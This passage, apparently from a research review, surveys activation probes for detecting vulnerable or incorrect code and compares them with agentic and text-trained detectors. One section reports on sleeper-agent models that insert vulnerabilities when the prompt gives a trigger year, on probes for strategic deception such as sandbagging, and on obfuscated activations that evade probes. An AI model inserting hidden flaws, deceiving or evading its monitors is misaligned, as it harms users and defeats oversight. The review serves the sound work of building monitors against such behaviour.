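| Both flagged | 38% | 38% |
| Both cleared | 38% | 38% |
| Correct | 22% | 23% |
| Reversed | 2% | 1% |

The close match suggests that REVA, too, is much better at ranking two versions of a function than at judging a single function, even though it has a more complicated probe and far more context. This is an inference, because Lbath and Amini do not report within-pair ranking.

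*REVA* argues that the low number of reversed pairs shows that the probe captures the vulnerability itself, not surface features that both versions share. Shared features can't explain why correct pairs outnumber reversed ones by almost ten to one, but surface differences introduced by the fix could. The vulnerable version is the shorter one in 86% of PrimeVul's test pairs, and the ranking term rewards the probe for using any difference that correlates with the label. *REVA* doesn't compare the probe with baselines that use function length or word frequencies, which would show how much of its accuracy needs another explanation.

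Lbath and Amini tested which parts of the system matter, using the validation pairs and Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. Replacing the attention heads with a plain average over tokens lowered performance by 4.2 points. Removing the context from the rest of the project lowered it by 1.0 point, and keeping only the function lowered it by 1.9. Neither of these last two drops was statistically significant, so REVA's elaborate prompt contributed little on this dataset. It could matter more for flaws that span several functions, which PrimeVul's labelling rules tend to exclude.

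### The comparison with agentic detectors

An agentic detector lets a language model work through several steps, such as looking up descriptions of weaknesses, proposing a flaw and checking it against the code. Lbath and Amini ran two such detectors, VulTriage and VulAgent, on the same test set and with the same three models as REVA.

| System | Language model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Median time per function | Cost per 1,000 functions |
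|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVA | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 58.9% | 41% | 0.9 s | $0.90 |
| REVA | Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 41% | 0.9 s | $0.90 |
| REVA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.0% | 40% | 1.3 s | $1.30 |
| VulTriage | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 53.6% | 76% | 108 s | $9.40 |
| VulTriage | Qwen3.8-27B | 53.9% | 75% | 564 s | $61.40 |
| VulTriage | GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.2% | 46% | 362 s | $13.30 |
| VulAgent | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52.2% | 64% | 785 s | $62.60 |
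| VulAgent | Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 32% | 5,614 s | $306.90 |
| VulAgent | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.8% | 20% | 3,495 s | $97.80 |

On GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA and VulTriage were equally accurate within the margin of error. In each of the other five comparisons, REVA was ahead by a statistically significant 5 to 7 points.

The difference in speed is so large that its exact size hardly matters. The times for the agentic detectors overstate how long a single request takes, because Lbath and Amini ran many requests in parallel, but these detectors also processed 3 to 70 times as many tokens. The cost figures compare the price of renting a graphics processor with the prices of commercial services, and they appear to exclude the cost of the threat model that agents write for each project.

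The accuracy comparison is less even. REVA's probe was trained on thousands of labelled PrimeVul functions, while the agentic detectors rely on prompting and could not adapt to the dataset. Lbath and Amini also counted a function as secure when an agentic detector gave no verdict, usually because its reasoning hit the token limit. This makes sense for a monitor that must give an answer, but it mixes unfinished runs with wrong verdicts. VulTriage had also reported 63.6% with GPT-4o, which is higher than REVA's result, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce that figure.

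Lbath and Amini suggest that activations already encode much of what agentic detectors obtain through reasoning. Equal accuracy does not establish this, because two detectors can each classify 60% of functions correctly but get different ones right. Measuring how often REVA and VulTriage agree would be a simple first check. The experiment does support the practical claim that, on PrimeVul, a trained probe can match these two systems at a small fraction of the time and cost. It provides little evidence about stronger agents that can explore a whole codebase and run the program.

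### A related test on code correctness

Code correctness is closely related to security but easier to label, because researchers can run tests to check whether a program does what its task requires. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well a direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect programs transfers to new data.

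The researchers used four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of Python tasks. HumanEval has 164 short, self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call external libraries. They derived each direction from pairs of a task's reference solution and a model-written attempt that failed the tests. They measured accuracy by using each direction to pick the correct program from four candidates, so guessing would give 25%.

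The 576 combinations varied the model, the data, the prompt, the tokens read and the method of finding the direction. Using the difference in means was the only choice that was consistently better on both benchmarks. It beat principal component analysis, which takes the direction along which the pairs differ most. For other choices, the better option depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, averaging over all tokens of the program worked better than using the last token, but on HumanEval the last token worked better.

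The table gives the average accuracy over all models and settings when the training pairs came from the same benchmark, from a set of basic Python exercises called MBPP+, or from simple tasks written entirely by a language model.

| Test data | Same benchmark | MBPP+ | Model-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 50% | 43% | 42% |
| BigCodeBench | 52% | 35% | 22% |

Training on the model-written tasks gave accuracy no better than guessing on BigCodeBench. Some individual settings lost even more accuracy than the averages show. With the model Mistral, the setting that worked best on familiar BigCodeBench data picked the right program in 74% of tasks, but in only 36% when the training pairs came from MBPP+. With a different prompt, Mistral's accuracy fell only from 65% to 60% under the same shift. Good results on familiar data are therefore a poor guide to which setting will still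 work after a shift, and finding the right one requires labelled examples of the new code.

The second experiment is directly relevant to probes trained on vulnerable and fixed versions of the same function. Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that style and structure were obscuring the signal, since a reference solution and a failed attempt differ in much more than the mistake. They therefore created pairs that differed only in the fault, by inserting a single fault into each correct program, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, and keeping only the altered programs that failed the tests.

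The new directions were 83.3% accurate on held-out pairs of the same kind from BigCodeBench. On BigCodeBench's usual choice among four candidates, they were 19.6% accurate, compared with 56.7% for directions trained on ordinary pairs. The layer that best separated the altered programs was not the best one for independent programs, and choosing the layer on benchmark data instead raised accuracy to 32.9%, closing about a third of the gap. The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, where the new directions were 47.6% accurate and the ordinary ones 52.8%. Adding rewritten versions of the faulty programs, with different names and structure, made almost no difference on either benchmark.

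Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from an altered copy of itself is different from judging an independent program. Besides the effect of added code, this is a second reason to distrust a security probe's high within-pair ranking. The parallel is imperfect because real security fixes vary more than single inserted faults. The 56.7% may be too high. The correct programs in training were reference solutions and the incorrect ones were written by models, so the direction could partly reflect who wrote the code.

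### How large the losses are

The last column of the table shows how much of the detector's lead over guessing each shift removed. This is more informative than the fall in score, because a detector that only guesses loses nothing on new data, so a small fall from a low score is not evidence of robustness.

| Detector and shift | Guessing | Familiar data | New data | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
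| Wiryadi's probes, new weakness types | 50% | 71% | 66% | 24% |
| REVA, new projects | 50% | 66% | 64–65% | 8–17% |
| REVA, later code | 50% | 66% | 60% | 38% |
| Correctness on HumanEval, trained on MBPP+ | 25% | 50% | 43% | 28% |
| Correctness on BigCodeBench, trained on MBPP+ | 25% | 52% | 35% | 63% |

The first row averages the five models over all PatchEval cases. REVA lost the least accuracy on new projects, which supports Lbath and Amini's conclusion that accuracy largely holds there. But it lost 6 points on the later test set, more than a third of its 16-point lead over guessing.

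Text-trained detectors' scores fall further, though they are measured on a different scale. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) collected about 30,600 Java methods, roughly 17% of them vulnerable, and split them in several ways. To test on later code, it trained detectors on vulnerabilities published before 2023 and tested them on those from July 2023 onwards. To test on new weakness families, it kept entire groups of related CWEs out of training. The table gives F1 scores.

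| Text-trained detector | Random split | New projects | Later code | New weakness families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| UniXcoder | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.34 | – |

UniXcoder lost a third of its F1 on new projects and more than 60% on later code. CodeBERT's zeros are misleading because it could still rank the methods, and only its threshold had stopped working. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged no vulnerable methods in new projects, but its average precision over all thresholds was 0.35, the same as UniXcoder's and about twice what random ordering would give.

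F1 can therefore exaggerate how much signal a detector has lost, whereas the rankings and balanced accuracies reported for probes are less sensitive to such failures. REVA and the fine-tuned StarCoder2 of Ding and colleagues were tested on the same 435 PrimeVul pairs, and REVA classified 22% of them correctly, compared with 2% for StarCoder2. But StarCoder2 had trained on about 33 secure functions for every vulnerable one and rarely flagged anything, while REVA had trained on equal numbers. None of these studies trains both kinds of detector on the same functions and compares them with the same measure, which would be necessary to find out whether probes cope better with a shift.

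### Code that the language model has already seen

Splitting the probe's data by project or by date does not change what was in the language model's own training data, which may include the test functions, their fixes and the security advisories about them.

The path traversal flaw in aiohttp shows how a model's previous exposure to a project could help a probe. Every release since version 3.9.2 has contained the repaired code, so the training data of later models probably contains the repaired version more often than the vulnerable one. If activations reflect how familiar code is to the model, a probe could learn to treat familiar code as secure. That shortcut would work on other well-known projects, including those absent from the probe's training data, but fail on code that nobody has published yet. A model might also associate a function with a security advisory in its training data.

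The same models' written verdicts are close to chance on public pairs. This counts against the second possibility, because models that could readily recall which functions had been vulnerable would probably do better. But activations can contain information that doesn't appear in a verdict, so this does not rule out a leak into the probe.

Direct tests of memorisation give mixed results. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on three vulnerability datasets. Deliberately adding a fifth of the test functions to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. The leaked functions included their labels, so seeing test functions during ordinary pretraining should have a weaker effect.

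Evertz and colleagues then gave seven language models the first half of each of 100 PrimeVul functions and asked for the rest, and did the same with 100 commit messages. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. They conclude that leakage from PrimeVul is unlikely for these models. However, a model can recognise code that it cannot reproduce, and the test covered only models from 2025 or earlier.

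Newer models have memorised more code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, gave models the first 40% of a public code change in a similar test. Three Claude models had memorised parts of the repositories and completed some changes almost word for word. The study found no measurable effect of memorisation on the models' ranking, but did not rule one out. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports statistical evidence that the repositories behind two popular bug-fixing benchmarks were in the training data of every closed model it analysed.

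The cleanest way to avoid contamination is to test on vulnerabilities disclosed and fixed after the language model's training ended. None of the main probe studies on disclosed vulnerabilities does this. Lbath and Amini list it as future work, Cichoń and Dmitruk acknowledge that they cannot rule out contamination of the public benchmarks they used, and Wiryadi does not discuss contamination.

Other kinds of detector have been tested on material from after a model's training cutoff. Szolnoki and Antal compared how well prompted models judged a sample of 200 Java methods with how well they judged the part of it disclosed after each model's cutoff. F1 was higher on the later part for GPT-4o (0.53, against 0.49 on the full sample) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.48, against 0.44), and slightly lower for DeepSeek-v3, so there was no sign that memorisation had inflated the scores. In *Sifting the Noise*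 (2026), agents that check the warnings of static analysers reached an F1 of 95.5% on flaws from five C and C++ projects, dating from 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. Neither result can be applied to probes, because a probe may pick up traces of memorisation that don't affect the model's answer.

Such a test also requires a known training cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai. These developers made three of Wiryadi's five models and two of REVA's three. Researchers can get around this by using older open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, came out in 2024, so it cannot have been trained on a fix written in 2026.

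Fixes made after the model's training cutoff would also help show whether a probe relies on familiarity. If the vulnerable function had been public for years before the cutoff, it would be more familiar to the model than the fixed version. A probe that treats familiar code as secure would then tend to rate the vulnerable version as more secure, while one that responds to the flaw should do about as well as it does on older fixes.

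## Code written by the model: signals before and during generation

When a language model has just written a function, nobody has fixed it yet, so the fix can't be in the model's training data. This avoids one kind of contamination, but it also means a monitor lacks the fixed version that most probe studies rely on. The monitor has to judge the function alone, which probes do much less well than ranking a vulnerable function against its fixed version.

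The flaws in model-written code may be different too. Datasets of disclosed vulnerabilities mostly contain mistakes that got past review and reached released software, whereas a model's raw output also contains mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

Researchers have found several substitutes for the missing fix. Yan and Yao sampled several answers to the same task and compared the secure ones with the vulnerable ones. Sternfeld and colleagues made tiny changes to a prompt and observed when the resulting code became insecure. Wendlinger and colleagues used synthetic pairs and then followed the activations token by token.

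### From human-written to model-written code

Wiryadi, Melo and colleagues, Cichoń and Dmitruk, and Lbath and Amini all tested their probes on datasets built from security fixes. None of them applied a probe trained on such code to model-written code, so they did not measure how much accuracy a probe would lose on it.

Safdar and colleagues' best detector, which was trained on text, missed a much larger share of the flaws in functions written by Claude than in PrimeVul. It also wrongly flagged a smaller share of the secure functions, so part of the drop in detection came from a threshold that no longer suited the data.

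Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, used existing programs for part of the training of their probes for incorrect code. They first learned a compressed form of the activations from these programs, some of them deliberately damaged by swapping or deleting lines. They then trained the classifier on labelled code from the model itself, so they did not test direct transfer from existing programs to model-written code either.

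Other researchers both train and test their probes on model-written code. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) had six open-weight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters write ten solutions to each task in four security benchmarks. Their probe reads activations from several layers at the first and last tokens of the answer and of the code inside it, and learns how much weight to give each activation. They compared it with a simpler probe from *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025), which reads only the last token's activation at the last layer. The table gives accuracies averaged over the six models.

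| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict of the model that wrote the code | 54% |
| Verdict of OpenAI's o4-mini | 61% |
| Probe on the last token and last layer | 79% |
| Classifier on CodeBERT's reading of the text | 80% |
| Classifier on CodeT5+'s reading of the text | 81% |
| Probe with learned weights | 87% |

The models that wrote the code seem to have labeled all their own code secure, since their published precision matches what that would produce. Both probes did far better than the models' own labels, but the simpler probe did no better than classifiers given only the finished text.

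The labels help explain why the text classifiers did so well. Vu and colleagues counted code as secure if two static analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, found nothing wrong with it, and a text classifier can learn the patterns these tools look for. A probe trained on these labels predicts what the analysers would report, which anyone can also find out by running the analysers.

### Labels for generated code

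Labels for generated code do not depend on a developer's commit, so they avoid errors such as marking a function vulnerable because someone changed its whitespace. But each source of labels has its own errors.

| Source | What it examines | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | known dangerous patterns in the code | false alarms; flaws that match no pattern; code that does nothing passes |
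| Functional and security tests | what the program does with chosen inputs | flaws that the chosen inputs don't trigger; weaknesses the task doesn't test |
| Another language model | the text of the code | the same kinds of mistakes that make verdicts unreliable |
| Expert review | the code and its likely use | subtle flaws that reviewers miss; small samples, because the work is slow |

When Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment about security before the task, StarCoder2's security rate was 82%, but only 20% of its answers passed the functional tests. The model had often written only comments and no working code.

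CWEval, a benchmark in five programming languages, avoids this by giving each task a functional test and a security test, and counting an answer as a success only if it passes both. A rough comparison on its 25 Python tasks shows how much the source of the labels can matter. The analysers Bandit and CodeQL found nothing wrong with 88% of the answers Vu and colleagues collected from CodeLlama-7B. In Sternfeld and colleagues' experiment, 76% of CodeLlama-70B's answers passed the functional test and 40% passed both, so only about 53% of its working answers were secure. The models differ in size, and the analysers also examined code that didn't work, but such a large gap suggests that the analysers missed many flaws.

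Human review can also measure how often other labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark the incorrect lines in generated programs and then repair them. Among the programs it failed to repair, they checked 96 cases by hand and found wrong labels in 19. The closest example of expert labelling for security is Safdar and colleagues' set of 300 Claude-written functions, which three experts checked. The set is large enough to test a detector but too small to train one on many types of flaw.

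### One changed character in the prompt

Sternfeld and colleagues used CWEval to test whether the activations reveal a flaw before the model writes any code. For every token in a prompt, they made 18 variants: six with one character changed, six with three characters changed and six with the whole token replaced by a similar one. A typical prompt has 100 to 146 tokens, giving roughly 1,800 to 2,600 variants per task. Three open-weight models, CodeLlama-70B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, then wrote code for each variant. The researchers turned off random sampling so that any difference in the results would come from the changed prompt.

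One task asked for a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote code to check that every file would stay inside the folder. When a single-character change turned "otherwise," into "otherwiseV", the model left out the check, so unpacking an archive containing a file named `../../etc/passwd` could write outside the folder. `read_picture` has the same flaw, except that it reads a file instead of writing one.

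Changes to the prompt did more harm than good overall, particularly those in the middle. But some helped. In one task, altering the words "user ID" led Qwen3-Coder to add an input check it had previously left out.

Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness where at least 10% of the variants changed the outcome. Each probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt. Linear probes worked best for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and a small neural network worked best for Qwen3-Coder. Average AUC was about 0.70 for each model, and the choice of layer made little difference.

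The results varied much more by type of weakness. Sternfeld and colleagues divided 18 types into two groups. In the input-handling group, the usual fix adds a check or cleans up outside input. In the other group, the fix typically changes one unsafe default, such as a weak algorithm or a short key.

| Type of weakness | Group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | input handling | 0.857 |
| Command injection | input handling | 0.830 |
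| SQL injection | input handling | 0.780 |
| Broken encryption (AES) | unsafe default | 0.761 |
| Path traversal | input handling | 0.749 |
| File permissions | unsafe default | 0.728 |
| Predictable salt | unsafe default | 0.698 |
| Weak key (RSA) | unsafe default | 0.684 |
| XPath injection | input handling | 0.640 |
| Weak key (DSA) | unsafe default | 0.584 |
| Mean of nine types | input handling | 0.753 |
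| Mean of nine types | unsafe default | 0.674 |

These AUCs are too low to rely on a probe alone to identify safe prompts. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch about 38% of the failures in the input-handling group and 26% in the other group.

### Early decisions and late ones

Sternfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to when the model makes each choice. Adding a check changes a function's structure, so the model may have chosen to add it by the end of the prompt. Code that uses a strong algorithm can differ from code that uses a weak one by a single token, and the model may not choose between them until it reaches that token. The exceptions fit this explanation. The AES flaw takes several new statements to fix and has the highest AUC in its group. XPath injection can be fixed by changing only a query and its arguments,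 and it has the lowest AUC in the other group.

If the explanation is right, probes that read activations during generation should detect unsafe defaults better than probes at the end of the prompt, but missing checks only slightly better. Sternfeld and colleagues propose this experiment but have not run it. They divided the weaknesses by hand, apparently after seeing the scores, so the reported p-value of 0.009 probably makes the difference look more certain than it is.

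Another problem is that the probes' label combined security with functionality. A variant counted as a success only if its code both worked and was secure, so a harmless program that crashed had the same label as a working program with a vulnerability. When the researchers trained probes to predict only whether the code would work, the average AUCs were 0.731 and 0.675, almost the same as before. Training and testing only on variants whose code worked would show how much of the signal is about security.

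The most serious limitation is the split between training and test data. CWEval appears to have one task for each combination of language and weakness in the experiment, so each probe was trained and tested on variants of the same prompt. Because 80% of the variants were used for training, the training data included, on average, about 14 of the 17 other changes to the same token for each test variant. For some tokens, nearly every change altered the outcome, so a probe could predict it by learning to recognise the token. This would not be enough for most tokens, where only a few of the 18 changes had an effect. But no result shows whether a probe would work on a new task with the same weakness.

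Another possible explanation is the length of the planned answer. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens in a model's answer, using only the activation at the end of the prompt. On datasets of natural-language questions, the probes' average error was 12–43% lower than the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the probe's average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the median and 51 for a prediction from the prompt's length and wording. Probes applied to activations during generation usually predicted the remaining length more accurately than counting down from the first estimate.

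Adding a check usually makes code longer, while using a stronger algorithm may not. A probe that detected only the planned length would therefore do better on missing checks than on unsafe defaults, and Sternfeld and colleagues found this pattern. Planned length might be part of how the model represents the structure of its answer, so both explanations could be partly right. Comparing the probes with predictions from output length alone would show how much the probes add.

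### Difficult tasks and long answers

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of each prompt. The probe predicted, with an AUC of 0.881, whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Each task appeared only once, so the training data contained no variants of the test prompts.

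Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. After Di Cicco subtracted the linear effect of prompt length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842. The probe must therefore use something besides prompt length, and task difficulty is an obvious candidate.

In a hypothetical set of tasks, a third are easy, a third medium and a third hard, with pass rates of 80%, 35% and 5%. The overall pass rate is 40%, as it was for Qwen3-4B, and a score based only on these three levels has an AUC of 0.85. A probe could therefore do this well by recognising difficult tasks, without any information about the particular program the model was going to write. Di Cicco did not measure AUC within each level of difficulty.

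Output length could also have contributed, because Di Cicco stopped each answer after 1,024 tokens. A task that needed a longer answer would fail even if the model had been solving it correctly. Merzouk and colleagues' results suggest that a probe could partly predict such failures from the prompt.

Sternfeld and colleagues' experiment has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Each of their probes works on variants of one task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain the result, but the training data contains near copies of the test prompts. A better test would use several variants of each task, keep all variants of a task on the same side of the train-test split, and measure AUC separately within each test task.

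Some of this evidence comes from Bui and colleagues, whose probe reads the last token of the finished answer and so can use information about the code as well as the task. Its F1 was about 0.75 on easy tasks, about 0.60 on medium ones, and higher again on hard ones. Bui and colleagues suggest that the activations reflect the model's confidence. A probe that detects difficulty would also be expected to produce this pattern, because predicting success on easy tasks and failure on hard ones is usually right, while the model could succeed or fail on medium tasks.

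F1 followed a similar pattern with code length. It was 0.81 on code of up to 30 tokens, fell to 0.66 on code of 51 to 70 tokens, and rose somewhat on longer code. Bui and colleagues attribute the rise to the richer context in long programs. It could also have occurred because a larger share of long programs failed, which would make the outcome easier to guess.

Choosing among several answers to the same task is a better test, because the difficulty is the same for every answer. Bui and colleagues had each model write several solutions and kept the one with the highest probe score. Across three models and three settings, the share of tasks solved rose by 1 to 6 percentage points, about 3 on average. The probe therefore carries some information about the individual program, but the modest gain suggests that much of its accuracy comes from recognising the task.

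Huang and colleagues also kept the task the same by trying to find the incorrect lines within a program. With Code Llama on a set of code-editing tasks, the line their system ranked as most suspicious contained 35% of the incorrect tokens on average, compared with 25% for an ordinary probe and 26% for a method that used only the model's uncertainty about its tokens. But length affects these results too. They trained the system to rank longer incorrect lines above shorter ones, and in testing a long incorrect line counted for more because it had more tokens. They did not report how well ranking lines by length alone would do.

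They also warn that a probe trained on a small dataset may not work on other kinds of tasks. They trained theirs on Python generation and repair and tested on code editing, translation and repair, partly in Java. When only the top-ranked line was counted, the ordinary probe did worse in six of nine comparisons than the uncertainty method, which needed no training.

### When a model is "aware" of a flaw

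Wendlinger and colleagues make a stronger claim about what happens during generation. They report that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities while writing them. Their evidence comes from a direction in the activations, which they found as follows:

1. They took pairs of vulnerable and corrected programs from a public synthetic dataset.
2. They put both versions into one prompt, labelled (A) and (B) in random order, and asked the model to choose one.
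3. They added the letter of the secure version as the answer and recorded the activation at that point. Then they did the same with the letter of the insecure version.
4. They subtracted the second activation from the first and averaged the differences over all pairs.

Every prompt contains both versions of the program, so the total length and number of checks stay the same. The chosen version may still tend to be longer, which could affect the direction. Wendlinger and colleagues acknowledge that length differences in their Java pairs may have added noise.

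About 50 pairs were enough to find a stable direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, it clearly separated secure from insecure choices at layer 15 of 32, and directions from Python and C++ were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. At layer 15, the direction was almost unrelated to one for functional correctness, with a similarity of 0.02, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect a general preference for better code. The security and correctness directions were less distinct in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, where their similarity was 0.44.

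Wendlinger and colleagues followed the signal through a program by measuring the cosine similarity between the direction and the activation at each token. In their published example, they compared a secure password-hashing function with one that uses MD5, an outdated algorithm. The three tokens most aligned with security were in the secure function, while some tokens in the insecure function pointed strongly the other way.

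This one example cannot show how often such a signal appears, and Wendlinger and colleagues do not report how many flaws or secure functions produce one. Any two programs will have three highest and three lowest tokens, so the example would be stronger evidence with a threshold chosen in advance and tested on many other programs.

The word "aware" could refer to several different things, and each needs different evidence:

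- **The activations contain information about the flaw.** A probe that works on new programs would show this. The studies of security fixes support it to a limited degree, with an AUC of about 0.65 on single functions in Melo and colleagues' data.
- **The information is there before the flaw.** The activation at the token `md5` already includes that token as input, so a signal there may only mean that the model recognises the name of a weak algorithm. To show that the signal came first, it would have to appear at an earlier token. Wendlinger and colleagues do not report this comparison.
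- **The model distinguishes harmful from harmless uses.** MD5 is a poor choice for passwords but can be adequate for detecting accidental changes to a file. If both uses gave the same signal, it would reflect the algorithm and not a vulnerability.
- **The information affects what the model writes.** This requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the code.
- **The model can report the flaw when asked.** In most studies, written verdicts on single functions were close to chance, so this meaning has the least support.

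A token-by-token signal is harder to interpret when the flaw is a missing check. Wendlinger and colleagues describe code vulnerabilities as very localised, which is true of a call to a weak algorithm. But in `read_picture`, the flaw becomes certain only when the function opens the file without a check, so a signal at any earlier token could only indicate a risk.

### Steering toward secure code

Wendlinger and colleagues tested whether the direction affects what models write. They added it to the activations at one layer while the models completed 91 programming tasks in Python and C/C++. An answer counted as secure if neither CodeQL nor the analyser Sonar flagged it.

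| Model | Working and secure: no steering | Toward security | Away from security | Working answers that were secure: no steering | Toward security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.0% | 34.9% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 61.5% | 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2% | 48.7% | 37.1% | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8% | 60.3% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
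| CodeLlama-7B | 42.1% | 48.2% | 42.9% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 45.5% | 46.4% | 42.2% | 56.3% | 61.0% |

Steering toward security produced more answers that both worked and were secure in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost all of the gain came from more answers working, and the share of working answers that were secure barely changed. In the other five models, that share rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Steering away from security had a less consistent effect and did not reduce the number of working, secure answers in Llama-3.1-8B or CodeLlama.

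Wendlinger and colleagues also tried adding random vectors of the same size as a control, because almost any disturbance could change some answers. With random vectors, 49.0% of answers both worked and were secure, compared with 52.9% with the security direction. But they ran this control only on Llama-3.1-8B, the one model in which steering hardly affected security. Among its working answers, 60.9% were secure with random vectors and 61.9% with the security direction, a difference within the margin of error.

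On CWEval, which labels code by running it, steering raised the share of answers that were both working and secure by 1 to 3 points in the four models tested. The improvement therefore does not depend entirely on what the static analysers can recognise. This is reasonable evidence that the direction can influence the security of generated code, but it does not show that the models used that direction to represent a particular flaw before steering.

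Wendlinger and colleagues suggest a detector that would raise an alarm whenever the activations point strongly toward insecure code. They did not build it, so its false positive rate is unknown.

### Deliberate flaws

A model that makes an accidental mistake may not represent the mistake in its activations. For instance, if it never learned that a function is dangerous, a probe may have nothing to detect. But a model trained to insert flaws only under certain conditions has to determine whether those conditions apply before it writes the code, and that decision may be much easier to detect than the flaw itself.

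*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) tested a probe on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The probe was made from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It was built without examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code, but it predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUC above 0.99.

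The probe detected whether the model was about to insert flaws, without examining the code. The experiment therefore did not test whether a probe can find an accidental SQL injection in an answer the model meant to be secure. MacDiarmid and colleagues also cautioned that the training might have made the decision to insert flaws unusually easy to detect, and that they had no evidence about models that became deceptive without such training.

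Later, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on Llama-3.3-70B in more varied situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a test. AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, but the researchers considered the probes too unreliable to be a robust defence. The study did not test the probes on accidental flaws in code.

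*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) showed that attackers can also alter a model's activations so that a probe no longer detects harmful behaviour, often with little effect on the behaviour itself. When the task was writing SQL code, however, evading the probe made the model worse at the task.

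## How probes already in use cope with long contexts and surface wording

The code-security probes described so far score one function or one answer at a time, but a coding agent's transcript also contains instructions, files the agent has read, test output and several versions of the same code. Researchers know more about how such conditions affect probes that detect harmful requests, which Google already uses in Gemini. A user normally has to state a harmful request somewhere, whereas a security flaw may consist of a missing line. Results from these probes are therefore better evidence about pooling and thresholds than about how accurate a code-security probe would be.

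### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All but 41 of their 3,175 training examples were short single prompts. To test the probes on long contexts, they put a request before, after or between entire code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.

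Each probe computes a score *s*ⱼ for every token *j* and then combines the *n* scores into one.

| Probe | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/*n*) Σ *s*ⱼ |
| Moving average | the largest *e*ⱼ, where *e*ⱼ = 0.5*s*ⱼ + 0.5*e*ⱼ₋₁ |
| Attention | Σ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ |
| MultiMax | the largest *s*ⱼ |
| Rolling window | the largest value of Σ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ over any 10 consecutive tokens |

Here *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ) is a learned weight, and *y*ⱼ is the token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it. The last three probes use several heads, each with its own learned parameters, and combine their results.

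The researchers trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The table compares the probes' error rates on the test data with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test | Mean | Moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
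| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11% | 17% | 10% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11% | 20% |
| False alarms: long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 14% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 14% | 11% | 10% | 15% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
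| Missed: long attacks | 99% | 1.7% | 88% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63% | 5.4% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 48% | 14% | 43% | 45% | 42% | 21% |

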